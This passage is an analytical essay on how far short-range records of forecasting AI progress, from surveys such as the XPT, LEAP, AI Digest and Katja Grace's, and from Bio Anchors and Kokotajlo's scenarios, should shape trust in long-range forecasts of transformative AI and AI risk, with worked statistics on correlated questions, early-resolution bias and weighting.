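In the later project with 22 people, the institute looked for short-range questions that do divide the two sides. One side put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. The institute asked both how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. Karger said the best of these questions could be expected, on average, to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and they expected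 similar chances of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was about when things would go wrong, which a question that resolves in 2030 can't settle unless one side expects trouble very soon.

The institute concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible", and it will repeat the comparison when the next questions resolve in 2030.

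### Forecasters who predicted each other well

Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts, a skill the institute calls intersubjective accuracy, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute is testing whether this skill can serve as an early sign of who will forecast accurately at long range.

On its own, the finding is a poor reason to lower one's estimate of the risk. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. If most participants gave low probabilities, those who did so could predict the others' answers well just by assuming the others agreed with them, while those with high estimates would guess too high. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate how worried the others were.

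Small probabilities make the effect larger. Suppose the typical participant puts a risk at 1%, and two others each assume that everyone agrees with them. If one believes 0.01% and the other 25%, the first is wrong about the typical view by less than one percentage point and the second by 24 points. The skeptic looks like a much better judge of other people, but both made the same mistake, and neither has shown anything about the risk itself.

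## How have forecasts of AI fared over one year and over ten?

Only four of the XPT's first resolved questions were about what AI systems can do, and both groups gave too little probability to what happened. Much larger sets of AI forecasts have resolved since. Most of them covered about a year, but a few were made between 2016 and 2021, so they can be compared with five to ten years of events.

### A survey for 2025

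Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, analyzed the answers. Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and their views were unusual. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

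| Measure | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults to fix | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
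| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies not to publicize high Cybench scores, since a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny.

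Respondents underestimated revenue the most. AI Digest's starting figure was out of date, because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But even from that base, tripling, which was at the high end of the growth respondents expected, would have brought revenue to only $19 billion, and it grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated public worry about technology by a factor of about three.

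The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give.

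Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those with later dates and were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. One reason the two groups' accuracy didn't clearly differ is that people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for human-level AI was about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. Much of their disagreement comes from how far each trusts benchmarks as a sign of general ability, so another year of scores would do little to settle it. AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, and those questions resolve at the end of the year.

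### Most forecasts since then have been too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a broader membership of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys.

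Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared several forecasts with events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds the figures on time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
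|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

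Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, by the end of 2027. By Todd's account, the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

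In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a subject on which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. Every year, the best human forecasters, and the AI systems that now rival them, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year.

Alexander adds that some experts see no problem. The errors have not all been in the same direction. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August. Progress on that measure was only about 50% faster than the historical rate.

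*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, supports the same conclusion. It covers the most prominent public predictions. Five had been settled by September, and four of those were wrong because progress was slower than predicted, such as the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. Bold predictions attract attention, so a list of prominent ones will contain more predictions of overly fast progress than a survey of ordinary forecasters would. Such a list also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, so the heads of AI companies can look inaccurate there but fairly accurate in Todd's comparison.

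### Many correct calls can be one correct bet

A long run of AI forecasts that were all too low may not show bias. A well-calibrated forecaster's medians will be too low about half the time, so such a run would be strong evidence of bias if the questions were independent. But forecasts about AI mostly depend on how fast the underlying models improve, so one ordinary underestimate of that speed makes nearly all of them too low.

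Todd's explanation of his own errors fits this. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last or progress would return to its old pace. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, so when the faster pace lasted, he underestimated progress on one benchmark after another. Epoch AI found that models that score higher on one of the survey's five benchmarks tend to score higher on the others, perhaps because all five reflect one general level of capability.

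Suppose a forecaster must answer 20 questions on whether different benchmarks will each pass some threshold by the end of the year. All 20 will pass if the fast trend continues, and none will if it ends. A careful forecaster thinks the trend has a 30% chance of continuing and answers 30% on every question, while a bolder one answers 80%. If the trend continues, the bolder forecaster scores better on all 20 questions, with a Brier score of 0.04 against 0.49.

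On the careful forecaster's view, the chance of all 20 events happening was 30%, so the results favor the bolder forecaster by 80 to 30, as a single question would. If the events had been unrelated, each with a 30% chance, the probability of all of them happening would have been about one in 30 billion, and we would conclude that the careful forecaster was badly wrong.

Real questions are less extreme than this, and the standard formula for correlated observations shows how much is lost:

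effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 questions count as about two independent questions, and adding more can never raise that above two. In the reliability formula that fits the Good Judgment Project's data, 100 independent questions give a reliability of 0.86, and two give 0.11. The correlation of 0.5 is only a guess, but even at 0.1, 100 questions count as about nine independent ones.

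The fast forecasters' run of hits counts for about as much as one correct forecast of the speed of progress, which makes it less impressive. The slow forecasters' run of misses is less damning for the same reason. Being right about speed once still counts for something, because speed is what most people want to know.

### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the median dates in 2023 and at first thought their accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, six dates were too early and six too late, and only one error fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. They had been nearly sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds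 by then, but it had not.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. This time nine milestones arrived before the median forecast date and none after it, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% intervals.

| Milestone | Median date in the 2016 survey | Median date in the 2022 survey | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
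| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

Researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted that some milestones were years away when AI had already reached them. Those questions may have misled them, but ChatGPT reached five other milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.

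Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and add it to the current year. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone moved back by three years. If something happens in 2023, a person who always says "about seven years" will look accurate if they answered in 2016 and badly wrong if they answered in 2022. A forecaster can therefore easily get a good medium-range record by chance. The record belonged to the profession rather than to individuals, since only 45 of the 740 researchers in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016. The 2022 group's forecasts for the next few months were far worse than the 2016 group's for the next seven years.

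The researchers were also poor at predicting which milestones would come first. Alexander puts the correlation between the order expected in the 2022 survey and the actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers' answers on human-level AI depended on the wording. In 2016, the median date was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for the automation of every occupation, although Grace considers these the same question.

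Since Alexander's grading, the biggest errors have been in mathematics. The 2016 researchers expected AI to take 50 years to prove publishable theorems, but it was doing so within ten. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Researchers didn't expect this even at the end of 2024, when the median forecast of more than 1,000 of them was 2054 for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. Nine other milestones that were unresolved when Alexander graded the list had a median date of 2026, including a song that reaches the US Top 40 and a robot that can assemble any Lego set. These nine are the ten-year forecasts in the strict sense, and they are now due for grading.

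### The Bio Anchors report

The best-known long-range forecast of the period had a different method. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report, usually called *Bio Anchors*, that estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparison with biology, for example with the computation that a human brain performs. She then estimated how fast the computation available for training was growing. The time until the two meet is

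years = log(computation needed / computation available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's median forecast was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, found that most of her report had held up. Progress did come from ever larger training runs, and she roughly foresaw how much companies would spend on them and how fast chips would get cheaper. The exception was algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. She assumed it would be about 30% a year, but it was about 200%.

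Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. At the faster rate, a trillionfold gap would close in about 12 years instead of about 22. The review cites John Crox, who put the measured values into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which moved the median from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her 30% estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She chose a lower figure because she suspected that researchers improve faster on simple tests than on the broad abilities that matter. Later work found instead that progress is slower on old, easy tasks and faster at the frontier. She had written in the report that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other input.

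The review treats the 2050s forecast as a miss. That is reasonable, but it is too early to score the forecast, because transformative AI has not arrived and the review can only compare one forecast with newer ones. The review also shows that a correct date proves little about the reasoning behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued at the time that the date should be earlier, partly because researchers would probably find a new paradigm before the 2050s. Events have moved towards his earlier date, but without the new paradigm.

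### Does anyone have a record at both ranges?

Cotra's forecasts come close to testing whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. She finished third of 421 in AI Digest's survey for 2025, which puts her among the best short-range forecasters of AI on record, but her long-range estimate now looks about 20 years too late. The test isn't clean, because she made that estimate in a report about four years before the survey and had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Her long-range record is also a single date for something that hasn't happened.

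Her more recent forecasts show that a strong forecaster's results can be uneven within a year. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra (2026) graded in August the forecasts she had made in January. For each of five fields, she had named one task that she gave AI an 80% chance of doing by December and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. An AI system had finished a Pokémon game by May, as she expected. None had come near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Her forecast for time horizons was clearly too low by early March.

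Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known record over a longer period. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, goes through it claim by claim and finds that the technical forecasts mostly held up:

- Text predictors would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves while they reason, and then agents.
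- The largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.
- 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant.

The political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, and neither happened to the extent he feared. *AI 2027*, the scenario he published with colleagues in 2025, shows the same pattern. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. But China has not merged its AI laboratories into a single project, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

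Nardo thinks the technical success came from taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when they implied something that sounded like science fiction. If so, most of the correct predictions in the 2021 story follow from one idea. They are still better evidence than 20 benchmark results from a single year, because the trend could have broken in any of the five years and Kokotajlo's story depended on it continuing. But the story has no probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. It also became famous partly because it turned out well. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we can't tell how remarkable his success was without looking at the failures too.

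None of these forecasters has stated probabilities at both short and long range on enough separate questions to tell skill from luck. Kokotajlo's five-year story is medium-range, and the 2016 survey is long-range but shows only how the panel did as a whole, not which members did best. Nardo's point about politics raises a further doubt, because what happens after AI becomes very capable will depend more on governments and voters, and the method that earned Kokotajlo his reputation doesn't work for predicting them.

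### Dates that moved in 2026

Some forecasters have moved their long-range dates this year because of short-range surprises. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's date moved because time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed and because, after seeing a new model, he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

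In November the same group, the AI Futures Project, moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The main reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's own model had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance, even with its most bullish member's settings.

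Before METR's estimate, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. Simple extrapolations of recent trends, made without the group's full model, now put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028.

LEAP's members have also changed their forecasts, but far less. In the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. They had expected slower progress than the experts when the panel began, but between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 they raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Experts still expected slightly more impact. Both groups watched the same benchmarks as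 the AI Futures Project, but their median dates are some 20 years later.

The LEAP question will be hard to score because it resolves when more than half the panelists agree that such AI exists, which means forecasters are predicting the panel's later opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its first report because of confusion over a question with this design, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

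Revising a forecast date is also no evidence of skill. It shows that the forecaster was surprised, and even a revision in the right direction means the earlier forecast was wrong. Forecasters who notice that their dates keep moving earlier should ask why they don't move them further now. A forecaster who uses the available evidence well should expect the next revision to go either way.

### The Millennium Prize question

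A long-range forecast can resolve before its deadline, which affects accuracy scores. In 2025, for example, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median expert estimate was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

The answer turned out to be "yes" in little more than a year, about 14 years before the deadline. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

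The table shows the Brier scores and the yearly chance that each forecast implies if the chance was the same in all 15 years.

| Expert | Chance by 2040 | Implied chance each year | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 30% | 2.4% | 0.49 |
| Median | 60% | 5.9% | 0.16 |
| Upper quartile | 81% | 10.5% | 0.04 |

The median expert gets a good Brier score and the upper quartile an excellent one. But the score doesn't depend on when the event happened, and the timing should have surprised them all. Even the upper quartile's forecast implies only about a one in ten chance of the event happening in the first year, and less if the expert thought AI would need time to improve.

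The 5% that top forecasters gave in the summer of 2026 received a much worse Brier score, 0.90, but it may reflect nearly the same belief. An event with a 5% chance of happening in each half-year has a 77% chance of happening by the end of 2040. Someone who held exactly that view would have scored 0.90 on the question about 2026 and 0.05 on the question about 2040, and so would seem bad at short-range forecasting and very good at long-range forecasting.

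Early-resolution bias is a larger problem. As in the PredictionBook data, a question can resolve "yes" in any year but usually can't resolve "no" until its deadline. Before then, nearly all the long-range questions with known outcomes are ones where the event happened, so scoring them favors forecasters who gave high probabilities.

Suppose that at the end of 2025 two people forecast whether each of 100 AI milestones will happen by the end of 2040. Fay expects fast progress and gives each milestone an 80% chance. Sam gives each a 45% chance. Three milestones happen every year, 45 in total, so Sam was perfectly calibrated and Fay was far too confident.

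| Scored at the end of | Questions resolved | Fay's Brier score | Sam's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15, all "yes" | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 2035 | 30, all "yes" | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 2039 | 42, all "yes" | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 2040 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

For 14 years, Fay looks like the much better long-range forecaster. The ranking reverses in the final year, when the 55 milestones that didn't happen count.

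The same bias affects the list of forecasts that AI has beaten since 2025. A forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but it can't prove too high until 2030. Todd wrote in October, when even forecasts for the end of 2026 could only have been shown to be too slow. The record is more mixed where the deadlines have passed. AI Digest's respondents guessed too high on some measures and too low on others, and most of the settled predictions on AI Forecast Ledger were too fast. The size of the misses still matters a lot, because the choice of questions alone can't explain why AI passed the panel's FrontierMath forecast more than three years early.

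An early "yes" is also evidence. If the chance of a solution was constant over time, a solution within the first year was about four and a half times as likely on the upper quartile's view as on the lower quartile's. That should move people towards the faster view, as long as they also count the milestones that haven't happened but that either side thought might have by now.

Asking about intermediate dates removes most of the bias. If Fay and Sam had each assumed a constant yearly risk over the 15 years, Fay would have given every milestone a 42% chance by the end of 2030 and Sam 18%. All 100 questions resolve in 2030, with 15 milestones reached and 85 not. Fay's Brier score would be 0.20 and Sam's 0.13, which ranks them correctly ten years sooner.

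## How far should a short-range record move belief about transformative AI?

The first ten-year questions about AI that forecasters have answered with probabilities mostly resolve in the 2030s. Until then, some people will believe a forecaster about transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) because that forecaster did well on questions about the next year. They are relying on an inference with four steps:

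1. The short-range score reflects skill and not luck.
2. The skill carries over to questions that take ten years or more to resolve.
3. It carries over from geopolitics to AI.
4. It carries over to events that have never happened before.

### The evidence for each step

There is good evidence that scores reflect skill. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of predicting who would do well in forecasting tournaments. Accuracy in the previous season was the best predictor, with an average correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the current season, slightly higher than the Good Judgment Project's 0.65. Part of the correlation may reflect how many questions people answered rather than skill, because the measure multiplied accuracy by the share of questions a person answered, and people who answer many questions one season probably do so the next.

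Past accuracy had a correlation of only 0.13 with accuracy on a single forecast. Most of the drop comes from chance, since even an excellent forecast of 70% scores badly 30% of the time. Someone with a strong record is likely to do better over a hundred questions, but that record is weak evidence of who will do better on a single question, such as whether transformative AI will arrive by 2045.

Little of the evidence that forecasting skill carries over to longer horizons extends beyond about five years. In *Expert Political Judgment*, individuals who outperformed their peers on one-to-two-year questions also did so on longer ones, but experts as a group did not keep their lead over people forecasting outside their field. Muehlhauser reproduces the book's scores for both groups. Lower calibration scores and higher discrimination scores are better.

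| | Calibration, 1–2 years | Calibration, mostly 3–5 years | Discrimination, 1–2 years | Discrimination, mostly 3–5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

The experts started slightly ahead on both measures, but on the longer questions they were level on discrimination and behind on calibration. The differences are tiny (a discrimination score of 0.027 means the forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and 0.021 about 13%), so the experts lost only a small lead. In the 25-year study, by contrast, experts led on nuclear proliferation at five years and still led at 25. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, asked whether people who are well calibrated on short and medium horizons are also well calibrated on long ones. That question is still open.

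The evidence is mixed on whether forecasting skill carries over from geopolitics to AI. The Good Judgment Project's questions covered very different parts of world politics, and the same people tended to do well on all of them. But the XPT's superforecasters only tied with domain experts, and they assigned less than half the probability that the experts did to the AI results that occurred. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, cautions that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to long horizons or to events unlike those they have forecast before.

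Nuño Sempere adds a fact in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that I think makes it hard to settle the question with forecasting records.

Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, is relatively bullish on AI transforming society, while the superforecasters in the XPT were more bearish. Both groups had good short-range records, so deferring to forecasters with good records gives different answers depending on which group a researcher recruited.

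There is almost no evidence on whether short-range accuracy carries over to events without precedent. Tetlock picked questions for his early studies that suited base rates, and nobody has a base rate for the arrival of transformative AI. Sempere worries that the right hypothesis may not be among those anyone is considering. He gives the example of large language models, whose rise observers generally failed to predict, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on AI risk for years. A forecaster can weigh every hypothesis under consideration correctly and still be far off if the true one is missing.

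### What a good record is worth

A simple formula combines the four steps:

correlation of short-range score with long-range skill = √R × ρ

R is the reliability of the short-range score, and √R is the correlation between a person's score and their true short-range skill. ρ is the correlation between true short-range and long-range skill, so it reflects the longer horizon, the change of subject and the lack of precedent.

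Suppose R is 0.6, which is what about 25 questions would give in the Good Judgment Project, and ρ is 0.5, which is a guess because nobody has measured it. The result is 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.39. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average at short range would then have an expected lead of about 0.8 standard deviations at long range, a drop from the 98th percentile to about the 78th. If skill follows a bell curve, they have about a 20% chance of being worse than average at long range.

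The table gives the expected long-range lead, in standard deviations, of someone who is two standard deviations ahead at short range.

| Short-range record | Reliability | Lead if ρ = 0.1 | Lead if ρ = 0.5 | Lead if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 independent questions | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 25 independent questions | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 1.24 |
| 100 independent questions | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

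With ρ at 0.5, increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 raises the lead from 0.77 to 0.93, and even a perfect measure of short-range skill would only raise it to 1.0. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.8 multiplies the lead by eight. Once a forecaster has answered a few dozen independent questions, most of the uncertainty is about whether the skill carries over to long-range forecasts, and more short-range questions can't reduce it.

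The top row matters for records on AI because many AI questions depend on the same trend and may count as only two or three independent ones. If short-range skill carries over to long-range AI questions with a ρ of 0.8 for AI and 0.5 for geopolitics, a record worth two independent AI questions gives an expected lead of 0.53, while a record of 100 geopolitical questions gives 0.93. The geopolitical record would be the better guide as long as its ρ was above about 0.29.

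A ρ of 0.5 is fairly generous. If the changes in horizon, subject and precedent each reduce skill independently, ρ is the product of three correlations, which is 0.51 when each is 0.8. Someone who accepts 0.8 for both horizon and subject, but only 0.3 for events without precedent, should use a ρ of 0.19. With a reliability of 0.6, that cuts the expected lead to 0.3 standard deviations.

A lead in standard deviations may also be worth very little in accuracy if forecasters' scores converge at long range.

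### From a lead to a probability

Forecasters in the XPT estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. A reader who trusts both groups equally can average the two forecasts and get 5%. The question is how much a better short-range record should change the weights.

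The standard rule for averaging two independent estimates weights each in inverse proportion to its expected squared error. In the made-up tournament used earlier, the average Brier score was 0.15, and each standard deviation of skill lowered a forecaster's score by 0.03, so a lead of 0.77 standard deviations lowers it by 0.023. If half of the 0.15 comes from chance that nobody could have foreseen, a typical forecaster has an avoidable error of 0.075 and the better one has 0.052. The weights are then about 59:41 in favor of the better forecaster.

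Rounding the weights to 60:40 in favor of the superforecasters lowers the estimate from 5% to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 9% = 4.2%. A reader more impressed by the experts' lead on the XPT's AI questions would reverse the weights and get 5.8%. An estimate of 2% would require giving the superforecasters 87.5% of the weight, which no plausible reading of their record supports.

The method of averaging matters more than the weights do here. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, since this treats a change from 1% to 2% as large. The odds for 1% and 9% are about 0.0101 and 0.0989, and their geometric mean is 0.0316, or 3.1%. The drop from 5% to 3.1% is larger than the change from reweighting. Real forecasts are also sensitive to the method. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that two ways of combining Metaculus users' forecasts implied a 12.16%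 and a 3.66% chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by 2100.

### What quiet years show

Forecasting records are least useful for rare disasters. Sempere imagines a world where a catastrophe such as a pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to happen, and until it does, people who said 2% have a worse record than those who said roughly 0%.

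Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance each year, another gives it 0%, and three years pass without it. The first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.98³, or about 0.94, and the second gave it 1, so the odds on the first forecaster being right should fall by only about 6%. Someone who began at 50:50 should now put 48.5% on the 2% view. It would take about 34 years without the event to halve the odds.

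Ranking forecasters by Brier score makes a short record look more decisive than it is. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 0% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 2%. In each year it doesn't arrive, the first scores a perfect 0 and the second scores 0.0004. Even if 2% is exactly right, there is a 94% chance that the first forecaster is ahead after three years.

The same calculation works for the XPT's forecasts of an AI catastrophe. The last column gives the factor by which to multiply the odds on the experts' view if none has happened by that date.

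| No AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters' forecast | Domain experts' forecast | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.997 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.96 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.90 |

Someone who thought in 2022 that the two groups were equally likely to be right should still, after 78 years without a catastrophe, give the experts a 47% chance of being right. A catastrophe before 2050 would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nearly seven, but as Sempere points out, questions like this resolve too late for the answer to help.

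Ordinary AI questions can be more informative. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, the odds favouring the experts over the superforecasters are multiplied by nine. If he doesn't, those odds are multiplied by 0.92, a small shift towards the superforecasters.

### Arguments that skill carries over

Some habits of good forecasters aren't specific to world politics. AI Impacts quotes a summary of the Good Judgment Project in which the best forecasters were more open-minded and spent more time deliberating and updating. Starting from base rates is a similar habit. People who reason this way about elections might also do so about AI.

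It is less clear how much each habit helps at long range. Frequent updating improves the score on a question that stays open for months, because the forecaster can take in new information. It doesn't improve a single forecast about 2070 made today, though it is a reason to ask the same person again every year. Base rates help only when there are past cases to count.

Compounding risk over time did seem to help with 25-year forecasts, at least while risks stayed roughly constant. The proliferation experts in the study by Tetlock and colleagues were the best at it.

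Tetlock and colleagues also object to ignoring records altogether, arguing that giving top forecasters no weight implies certainty that an abrupt break has made the past entirely uninformative. The formula partly supports this argument, since any positive ρ justifies some weight.

But someone can also reach a weight of zero without certainty, by thinking that skill is as likely to reverse at long range as to persist. Equal chances of a ρ of 0.5 and a ρ of −0.5, for example, give an expected ρ of zero. That seems too pessimistic, because no study has found individual forecasters' rankings reversing. With a 60% chance of 0.5 and a 40% chance of −0.2, the expected ρ is 0.22, and our forecaster with a two-standard-deviation lead at short range keeps a lead of about a third of a standard deviation at long range.

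Tetlock and colleagues estimate that selecting superforecasters improves short-range accuracy by 25% to 40%, compared with 8% to 12% for training. If half of the gain from selection carried over, selection would still improve long-range accuracy by 12% to 20%.

Sempere calls weighting long-range forecasts by short-range accuracy a "Faustian bargain", because accuracy on near questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on distant ones. But the alternatives he lists don't seem great to him either. They include theoretical books, think-tank reports, online discussion and deferring to prominent intellectuals, and most of these sources have no scored record at any horizon. One option he considers is anchoring on a mixture of the best short-range forecasters and the most convincing theoretical views.

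The difficulty with the mixture is that somebody has to decide which theoretical views are convincing, and that judgment has no record behind it.

### Arguments that it does not

Sempere's main objection is that short-range forecasting may teach bad habits for the long range. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule for the next six months but may be a poor one for the next 20 years. Forecasters who learn such a rule from experience may not know where their intuition came from, so they can't tell when to drop it. Tetlock and colleagues raise the same possibility when they ask whether top forecasters were "niche-adapted" to ordinary conditions.

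If expecting little change were the main reason for good scores, the most accurate XPT participants should have given lower estimates of risk by 2100 than the others, and they didn't. Superforecasters can also adjust. Between 2025 and 2026, those on the LEAP panel raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did. But they were correcting earlier errors, which gives less reason to trust them than being right the first time would.

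The worry applies to AI specialists too. Progress was fast between 2023 and 2026, so a habit of expecting rapid change would have earned good scores for someone who built a record on AI questions in those years. If progress stalls in the 2030s, the same habit will make their forecasts less accurate.

Long-range forecasting also provides little feedback. Sempere notes that forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, and that they can't repeat this cycle many times on questions that take decades to resolve. A person might therefore be excellent at short-range questions after years of practice but have had no practice at long-range ones.

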